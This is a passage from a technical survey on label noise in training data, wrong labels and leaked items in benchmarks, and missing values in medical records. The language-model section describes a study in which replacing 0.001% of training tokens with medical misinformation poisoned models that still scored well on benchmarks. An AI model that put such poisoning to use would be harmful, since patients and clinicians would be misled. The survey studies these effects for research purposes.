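A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still classified more than 90% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set correctly. About ten of every 100 random labels are correct by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the true class was among the network's top five guesses for 70% of test images.

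Zhang and colleagues removed all connection between image and label, so a model could learn nothing from the labels that would apply to new images. In the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, a weak connection remained across many examples. They added noisy examples without removing clean ones, and found that losing clean examples does more harm than gaining noisy ones.

Their set-up also made memorisation difficult. In the main experiments, each image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. A network gives one answer per image, so it cannot reproduce a hundred conflicting labels and does best by giving the most common one, which is the correct one. To check whether this mattered, the group also drew the noisy examples from other images, starting from 2,500 clean labels, and got essentially the same results. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so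 that check cannot have gone beyond 23 noisy labels per clean one.

When each image occurs only once, a network can memorise wrong labels while also learning the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random labels. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly at every level, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

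Fitting wrong labels can make a model less accurate on new examples. Suppose 20% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random and a model copies the label of the most similar training example. It will be wrong on about 20% of new examples, even if the true pattern is obvious. With the same labels, a model that takes a majority vote among 11 similar examples will be wrong on about 1%, because the correct labels usually outnumber the flipped ones.

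### Why random errors average out

The mathematics of this averaging is much older than deep learning. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied labels with two possible values, each flipped independently with probability e. Let r be a classifier's true error, meaning its error against correct labels. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label in two situations:

- it is wrong and the label is right, with probability r(1 − e);
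- it is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − r)e.

Adding them gives

error on noisy labels = e + (1 − 2e) × true error

When e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower error on noisy labels. The best classifier is therefore the same for noisy labels as for correct ones. When e is 0.5, the factor is zero, every classifier has a 50% error on the noisy labels, and the labels contain no information.

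Noise does make good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. Take one classifier that is always right and another that errs on 10% of cases. On clean labels they are ten points apart. With 20% noise they score 20% and 26%, and with 40% noise 40% and 42%. Since the sampling error of a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)²:

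| Labels flipped | Signal left, 1 − 2e | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

The same squared factor appears in a general upper bound on the number of labels needed, which *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) credits to Angluin. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, so a better learning method could not remove it, even one that uses a quantum computer.

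Angluin and Laird also showed that a learner can discard every rule that contradicts any example when the labels are clean, but not when they are noisy. They give the example of a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers and wants, with 98% confidence, a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, 55 correctly labelled travellers are enough, but a single wrong label can make the official discard the correct rule. Angluin and Laird propose choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, although they proved that finding it can be computationally infeasible even for very simple kinds of rule. The lowest disagreement rate also gives an estimate of the proportion of wrong labels, since the correct rule disagrees with the labels exactly as often as they are wrong.

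With more than two classes, a model can learn despite a much larger share of wrong labels. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the true label has a share of 1 − e and each wrong one has e/(K − 1). The true label remains the most common as long as more than 1 in K labels are correct. For ten digits the limit is 10%, and 10.9% of the MNIST labels were correct in the most diluted experiment.

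In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on MNIST after replacing every label with a wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Networks can do this badly only if they have learned something about the true class, and here they had learned that an image's true class is never its label.

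The formula for K classes also predicts how much data is needed when random labels far outnumber clean ones. With α random labels for every clean one, the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 + α, so the total number of examples should grow as (1 + α)². Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean MNIST labels to reach 90% test accuracy at α = 10, and 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals are 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase, compared with a predicted increase of (51/11)², or about 21.5-fold.

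### Errors that follow a pattern

Averaging works because random errors point in different directions. It fails when they point the same way, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens when one class has more errors than the other. Let a be the probability that a true "yes" becomes "no", and b the probability that a true "no" becomes "yes". If an input is truly "yes" with probability p, the noisy label is "yes" with probability

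b + (1 − a − b) × p

Suppose a bank's records miss 40% of defaults but contain no false ones, so that a = 0.4 and b = 0. If an applicant's true probability of default is p, the probability of a recorded default is 0.6p. A model that predicts a default when this exceeds 0.5 will do so only if p is above about 83%. It will predict no default for applicants whose true risk is between 50% and 83%, and training it on more records with the same errors will not change that.

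Because the distortion is regular, the bank can undo it. The correct cut-off for the noisy probability is (1 − a + b)/2, here 0.3, which corresponds to a true risk of 50%. Natarajan and colleagues proved that training with suitably different penalties for the two kinds of mistake has the same effect. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods reached a test accuracy of over 88%. The correction depends on the error rates, but if the bank does not know them, it can tune the penalty by cross-validation.

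Errors that depend on the individual input are harder to correct. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) notes that human experts find some examples harder to label than others, so the error rate varies from one input to the next. As long as it stays below one half for every input, the true label still wins everywhere, although the difficult inputs need more examples. Once it exceeds one half anywhere, the best-fitting rule can be wrong. Angluin and Laird give a minimal example with two kinds of input, both of which are truly "yes":

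| Input | Share of examples | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 48% |

The correct rule, "always yes", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of the labels. The wrong rule, "no for A, yes for B", disagrees with only 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. A learner with unlimited data would therefore choose the wrong rule, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong. The overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on which inputs are mislabelled. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reaches the same conclusion with the example of a cancer test trained on fallible diagnoses.

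Noise does the most harm when an adversary chooses it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that learners can overcome random noise at any rate below one half, but that in several standard models of malicious noise, no learner can guarantee an error much below the noise rate (5% if an adversary controls 5% of the examples).

Label errors that follow a pattern do little extra harm if the correct label remains more common than any wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels to MNIST for every clean one and skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits. Test accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one.

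Averaging also works less well on small samples, because wrong labels can form the majority by chance. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label among three similar examples is wrong about 10% of the time, and the label of a lone example is wrong 20% of the time. Even purely random errors therefore do more harm to unusual cases, which have few similar examples to offset the errors.

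### Errors that people make

Most experiments on label noise flip the labels by computer. To study real mistakes, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected three new labels from online workers for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. About 40% of the images received at least one wrong label, and the majority label was wrong for about 9% of them. The paper also introduced CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

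These figures show that workers tend to make the same mistakes on the same images. If each label had an independent 18% chance of being wrong, at least one of three would be wrong for about 45% of images, and the majority would be wrong for only about 6%, since two workers who erred at random among nine wrong classes would seldom choose the same one. The actual errors fall on fewer images, and the wrong labels match more often. Some pictures look more like a member of the wrong class, and hiring more workers to label them would only produce a larger majority for the wrong label.

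For most images, though, the correct label remains the most common one. Rolnick and colleagues even found that noise skewed towards easily confused digits hurt slightly less than noise skewed towards arbitrary ones. They suggest this may help explain why networks often do well on carelessly labelled real-world data.

### What a network learns first

If a network can memorise all its wrong labels, its test accuracy depends partly on when training stops. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several types of network on images after randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels. Test accuracy rose early, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the corrupted training set kept rising. Earlier researchers had also found that networks learn common patterns first and individual wrong labels later.

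The usual explanation is that each training step averages the corrections from a batch of examples. Early on, the corrections from correctly labelled dogs point in a similar direction, while those from mislabelled dogs point in scattered directions and largely cancel out. Rolnick and colleagues describe noise as reducing the effective batch size, and found that larger batches made training more robust.

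Once the network has learned the common pattern, mislabelled examples can outweigh correctly labelled ones. How strongly an example pushes depends on how far the predicted probability of its label is from 1. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on every image. A correctly labelled image then pushes with a strength of 0.05, and a mislabelled one with at least 0.95. If 20% of the labels are wrong, their combined strength is at least 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, compared with 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the rest, so further training goes mostly into memorising the wrong labels.

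Early stopping means ending training before this happens, usually when accuracy on a validation set stops improving. The validation labels do not have to be clean. If their errors are random, the formula for noisy labels applies to them too, so the version of the model with the lowest error on the noisy validation set is also the best on clean data, apart from sampling error. This is not guaranteed if the errors are systematic.

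The benefit of early stopping depends on the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with the original labels and no regularisation, stopping at the best moment would have raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 63.2%, but they saw no potential benefit on CIFAR-10. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite a 2020 proof that gradient descent, the standard training method, is robust to label noise if it stops early.

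Researchers have also looked for ways to tell when to stop training without a validation set. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) measured the number of independent directions in which the training examples push a network's last layer. This number rises while the network memorises wrong labels and falls afterwards. Its peak averaged 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted, and in several settings it began to rise before test accuracy fell. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10N, where the wrong labels are human errors, and 94% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the rise were mislabelled. Bathula and Joshi identified the start of the rise only in retrospect, which is easier than recognising it during training.

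Baygorrea and Gomes tested another signal for when to stop training, based on how undecided a network's predictions are on average. It matched established stopping rules when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but did much worse at 60% or more. It also failed under systematic noise that always replaced a class with the next one, because the signal peaked within the first two passes through the data.

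### Memorising and generalising at once

Networks do not always learn the pattern first and the mistakes later. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. They used half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums as training data and replaced a share of the answers with random wrong ones. Arithmetic is useful here because a network cannot get unseen sums right by relying on their superficial resemblance to sums it has seen.

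The networks began to memorise the wrong labels slightly before they fitted the right ones. This happened with several training algorithms and network sizes, and with MNIST digits. Liu and Lu attribute it to each mislabelled example having a stronger effect on the network at the very start of training. Every step in these experiments used the whole training set, whereas most practical training uses small batches, so it is unclear how far the finding extends. But it weakens the assumption, used in early stopping and some cleaning methods, that what a network learns early is correct.

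Stopping early may also be unnecessary if the network retains the general rule while memorising mistakes. Liu and Lu found the correct rule in the finished networks even when 80% of the answers were wrong. Each unit's parameters, plotted against the numbers from 0 to 112, formed a wave with some irregularities. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency of each wave, test accuracy became almost perfect. This is less surprising given that the 80% noise was spread over 112 wrong answers, so the right answer had a share of 20% and each wrong one about 0.7%.

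For images the recovery is only partial. Ketha and Ramaswamy classified test images using the activity in a network's hidden layers instead of its final output. In most cases, test accuracy measured this way fell less after the early peak than the network's own accuracy did. They could transfer some of the improvement to the network without further training by editing the last layer's parameters. Liu and Lu knew what form the rule would take in the arithmetic task, but nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a dog in an image.

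Reducing memorisation can raise or lower test accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, attached an extra random label to every image and penalised networks whose internal features could be used to predict that label. The penalty suppressed memorisation on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, to 68.5%, but fell on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suspect that memorisation helps where a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that removing memorised examples lowers test accuracy more than removing random ones.

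### False statements in text

A language model's label is the next word, so a false statement in its training text is a wrong label. Training on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" raises the probability the model gives to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". As with other labels, it matters whether the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones, but two differences make text more vulnerable.

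An image classifier reports the most probable class, so a wrong label with a 20% share never appears in the output, but chatbots often draw each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If a fifth of the texts contain the wrong answer "Sydney" and the model has learned that proportion accurately, it will give that answer a fifth of the time.

The other difference is that false statements are seldom random. People who believe a medical myth repeat the same myth, whereas people who misremember a telephone number produce many different wrong numbers. The effect of a repeated false statement depends on its share of the texts on that subject, which can be large even when its share of the whole training set is tiny. For example, if a subject accounts for 0.005% of the training text and false statements about it account for 0.001%, they make up a fifth of the text on that subject.

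In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text in which medical misinformation replaced a known fraction of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. On the benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test medical models, these models scored as well as those trained on the original text.

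## Wrong labels and leaked examples in test sets

Alber and Yang's group trained language models on medical misinformation, and the models still did well on benchmarks, the standard test sets that researchers use to compare models. Faults in the test set can also make scores misleading. When a test label is wrong, a model loses a mark for the right answer, so its score understates how well it generalises. Scores can also be too high if test examples occurred in the training data, because the model can answer those from memory.

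### Label errors in ten test sets

Researchers know that training labels contain errors, but they usually treat test labels as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The estimated rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. The paper found 2,916 errors among the 50,000 labels (about 6%) in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set.

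Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used an automatic method called confident learning to find the suspicious ones:

1. A model estimates the probability of each class for every test example, without having trained on that example. A model that had trained on it might have memorised the wrong label.
2. These probabilities yield an estimated table of given labels against true ones. Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. If an image labelled "cat" has a probability of "dog" above the threshold for "dog", it counts as a probable dog.
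3. The method ranks the examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If the table implies that 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it flags the 40 examples with the lowest values.
4. Five online workers look at each flagged example and choose between the given label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three chose the given label.

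On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged examples had wrong labels. Many of the others were unusual but correctly labelled, such as an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit.

The method also misses errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Because the method had left 89% of the images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20%.

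That figure depends on what counts as an error. The experts counted a label as an error if the image showed two kinds of object but only one was labelled. Without those cases, their figures imply an error rate of about 9%. This is close to the 11.1% that *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports from a complete relabelling of the validation set, where a label was accepted if its object appeared anywhere in the image.

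### How wrong test labels affect scores and rankings

Suppose a model gives the true class for 98% of images, and 6% of the test labels are wrong at random. The model scores about 0.94 × 98% = 92%, because on a mislabelled image it is marked correct only if it happens to make the same mistake as the labeller. Even a perfect model would score only 94%. As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The share is less than a fifth for a model that is right on 70% of images, and about three quarters for the 98% model.

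The ranking of models survives random errors, as it does with noisy validation labels, but it can change if some models reproduce the labellers' mistakes more often than others. If w is the share of wrong labels, then

score = (1 − w) × (share right on correctly labelled examples) + w × (share of wrong labels reproduced)

If 6% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that gets 98% of the correctly labelled examples right and reproduces 10% of the wrong labels scores 92.7%. A worse model, which gets only 96% of the correctly labelled examples right but reproduces 60% of the wrong labels, scores 93.8%.

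Northcutt and colleagues found this kind of difference when they compared 34 ImageNet models on the images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. Over the whole validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged, because these images made up only 2.9% of the examples with a clear label. To find out when the ranking would change, they removed correctly labelled images at random. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the set.

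*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* suggests two explanations for why larger models scored worse than smaller ones on the corrected ImageNet labels. Larger models may be better at learning the labellers' regular mistakes, which appear in both the training and test labels. Developers may also have chosen the designs of newer models by their scores on these same wrong labels. The study does not separate the two explanations. Its method may also exaggerate the difference, because confident learning used a ResNet-50 to flag the images, and a label counted as corrected only if workers accepted the one the network suggested. That favours ResNet-50 and similar networks, including ResNet-18, on the corrected labels.

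Label errors can become far more common in test sets built to be difficult. When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers often keep only the examples that current models get wrong, and mislabelled examples are more likely to pass this filter. Guo gives a formula for the result:

share of wrong labels after filtering = (share before) × (share of mislabelled examples kept) / (share of all examples kept)

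Guo tested 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and found 1,892 images, or 3.8%, that all of them got wrong. These included about 21% of the mislabelled images, so the share of wrong labels rose from 11.1% in the full set to 11.1% × 21/3.8, or about 61%, in this subset. Only 11% of the remaining images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised, which is what a hard test set is meant to collect. It can help to have people select images after the filtering. For ImageNet-A, a published set of difficult images, people picked out clear pictures, and its label error rate is about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's.

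### Errors in language-model benchmarks

Test questions for language models can have more kinds of faults than image labels. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00".

*Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, contain errors. In December 2026 Liang Yue and Eric Vance reported running 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and finding 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is only 1.2% of the 5,406 questions, but a search limited to disputed questions misses any errors in the rest.

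Audits of harder benchmarks have found many more faults. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of them unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

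Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases, only 19 were the model's fault:

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grading fault | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
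| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |

In one case, the grading program gave no marks for P/(3√6) because the same answer was written as √6P/18 in the key. After corrections, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark.

The physicists reviewed only the HLE-Physics questions that the model had failed in every attempt of a separate run, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. The original score of 47% corresponds to about 96 questions, which is 82% of the 116 that remained, so removing failed questions is enough to explain the whole rise. The removals are justified if the questions really were faulty. But the physicists could not catch faulty questions for which the model had given the expected wrong answer, so the corrected score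 may be somewhat too high.

Faulty tests can also make models appear to have stopped improving. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the best models had levelled off at solving about 60% of the subproblems. Hu and Deng (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, corrected the defects they could confirm, and the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Of the defects that had lowered scores, 78% required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to find.

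Even expert review can miss most of the errors in very hard questions. Epoch AI first estimated that about one in 20 problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, had errors, based on a second review of a random sample. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review found apparent fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

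Programming benchmarks use hidden tests in place of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138, all of which an earlier model had failed at least once. Some tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions that used another name.

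The tasks come from public software projects, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or the original solutions. Such memorization helps a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that had introduced it.

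OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so some of its score comes from faults that helped it.

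### Test images with copies in the training set

If 10% of test examples leaked into the training data, a model with a true accuracy of 70% that answers all the leaked examples correctly will score 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%. Weaker models gain more, because they would have got more of the leaked examples wrong. With the same leak, a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 46%, and one with 95% scores 95.5%. Leakage that affects all models equally therefore shrinks the differences between their scores, but if only one model has trained on the leaked examples, it can score higher than a better model.

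Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for leaked images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person inspected the pairs, starting with the closest. About 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, mostly in the training set and a few within the test set. Most duplicates were altered versions of the same photograph, with shifted colours or a different crop, so a search for identical files would have missed them.

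The ResNet-110 network got 26.1% of the full CIFAR-100 test set wrong, but only 2.9% of the images with a duplicate in the training set. The error rate on the other images must therefore have been about 28.3%. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and measured an error rate of 29.2%. Across six networks, the replacement raised the error rate by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

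Having copies of test images in the training data does not always raise test scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports an experiment with models first trained on much larger image collections and then adapted to standard tests. Removing near-duplicates of those training images from the test sets barely changed the results. One likely reason is that the large collections used different labels, so a copied image did not come with its test label.

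### Test questions in training text

Some tests require a language model to write out a solution, not just match a question to a label. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how many times a model must see such solutions to memorise them. They trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

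Models trained on text containing up to ten copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, scores rose almost to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought scores back to practically zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

A hundred copies is a lot, since the test set has about 1.4 million tokens and 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, so the threshold may be lower for commercial models.

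Memorised solutions are also fragile, because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest. A model that recalls each token with 99% probability reproduces a 15-token solution 86% of the time but a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In line with this, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by up to a factor of 40 when Schaeffer and colleagues made the models choose words more randomly.

Developers usually try to remove test questions from training text by searching for matching strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same task in different words, which such searches miss. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering 1% of its pretraining text and all the data from later stages. A program selected the texts closest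 in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether they posed the same task.

They found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Several developers' filters, applied together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

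To see whether this matters, they gave Olmo 3 further training on duplicates of half of the questions in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. They did this for MBPP and two sets of reasoning puzzles, MuSR and ZebraLogic. As a control, they also tested the model on a related benchmark. For the reworded copies, the table gives one of several versions they tried:

| Training material | Score before | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
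|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

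On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions whose duplicates it had not been trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at new questions of the same type but not at related tasks. But reworded copies hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the gain with MBPP did extend to the related benchmark. The MuSR control is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before and after.

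They then tested a more realistic rate of duplication, estimating from the MBPP results that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without the copies. But the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions, so the estimated rate comes from a different benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without copies got worse during the later passes.

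### What a faulty test set can still show

Wrong labels and leaked examples distort models' scores more than their rankings. When Barz and Denzler removed the duplicates, the ranking of their six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two networks swapped places on CIFAR-10. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed 125 medical questions after an audit. All twelve models gained two to three points, and the order changed only for two models that had been tied. Even on ImageNet-Hard, where 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label, Guo found that correcting the labels moved the top ten models by at most two places. A comparison can still be wrong if the models' scores are very close or only one of the models has trained on the test questions.

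A single score is enough to bound the true accuracy if the share of wrong labels or leaked examples is known. If a share w of the labels is wrong, the true test accuracy lies within w of the measured accuracy, because correcting the labels can change the result on at most that share of examples. With 6% wrong labels, for example, a measured accuracy of 92% puts the true accuracy between 86% and 98%. If 10% of the examples leaked, a measured accuracy of 73% puts the true accuracy between 70% and 73%. The lower figure assumes the model got every leaked example right, and the upper figure assumes the leak made no difference.

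Random errors only in the test labels make the generalisation gap look larger than it is, because they raise the measured test error without changing the training error. Leakage between the training and test sets makes the gap look smaller.

Reworded duplicates are harder to correct for, because they can raise scores on questions that never leaked. Testing a model on new versions of the questions reveals memorised solutions, as it did with MATH, but a model trained on many rewordings may do well on the new versions too. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If the model improves on one benchmark but not the other, it has probably learned a type of question rather than the broader skill.

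## Missing values in medical records

Missing values differ from wrong values and wrong labels because the reason a value is missing can help a model make predictions. Budach and colleagues deleted values at random, which only removes information. In a hospital, however, a laboratory result exists only if somebody ordered the test, and doctors often order tests because something about the patient worries them.

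### What the timing of a test predicts

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing and the result of a laboratory test predict three-year survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals within one year. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one observation per patient at random, 8.9 million in all, and fitted models that used either the result or the timing. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and, for patients who had had the same test before, the interval since that test. Every model also included age, sex and race.

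Merely having a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included routine check-up tests such as cholesterol, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Among the 174 tests whose timing or result predicted survival better than age, sex and race did, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%).

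Among patients whose white blood cell count was tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Among patients tested at 4 a.m., only 85.4% of those with a normal count survived, because doctors seldom see patients at that hour unless they are seriously ill.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately limited each model to one kind of test, so the 68% doesn't mean that timing would predict better than a patient's full set of results. For most tests, the best model used both the timing and the result. A missing test also doesn't always mean a healthier patient. In *The C-Reactive Protein/Albumin Ratio Predicts In-Hospital Mortality Across Age Groups*, patients without the two blood tests in the title had shorter stays and higher mortality, perhaps because some died before anyone could test them.

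### Three kinds of missingness

Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, start from a classification that the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. It sorts gaps by what the chance of a missing value depends on:

| Kind | The chance of a gap depends on | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | nothing about the patient | A technician forgets to enter a result |
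| Missing at random, given what is observed | only values that are on record | Doctors measure cholesterol less often in young patients, and every patient's age is on record |
| Missing not at random | the missing value itself, or something else not on record | Heavy drinkers leave the question about alcohol blank |

The example of the forgetful technician comes from *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*. Many missing laboratory results belong in the last row. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because a patient looks grey and sweaty. Such patients tend to have high lactate, but nobody records how they looked. No one can tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing for this kind of reason, because checking would require the missing values.

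Rubin made his classification for estimating quantities such as averages and regression coefficients. For prediction, it matters more whether a gap is related to the outcome. *Comparison of missing data handling methods for variant pathogenicity predictors* cites evidence that a model can predict better from a table with informative gaps than from the complete table.

### Dropping incomplete rows

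The simplest way to deal with gaps is to delete every row that has one. If each of d columns lacks a share p of its values, independently of the others, then

share of complete rows = (1 − p)ᵈ

With 20 columns that each lack 5%, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the rows survive, although 95% of the cells are full.

| Missing in each column | 5 columns | 20 columns | 100 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
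| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% | practically 0% |

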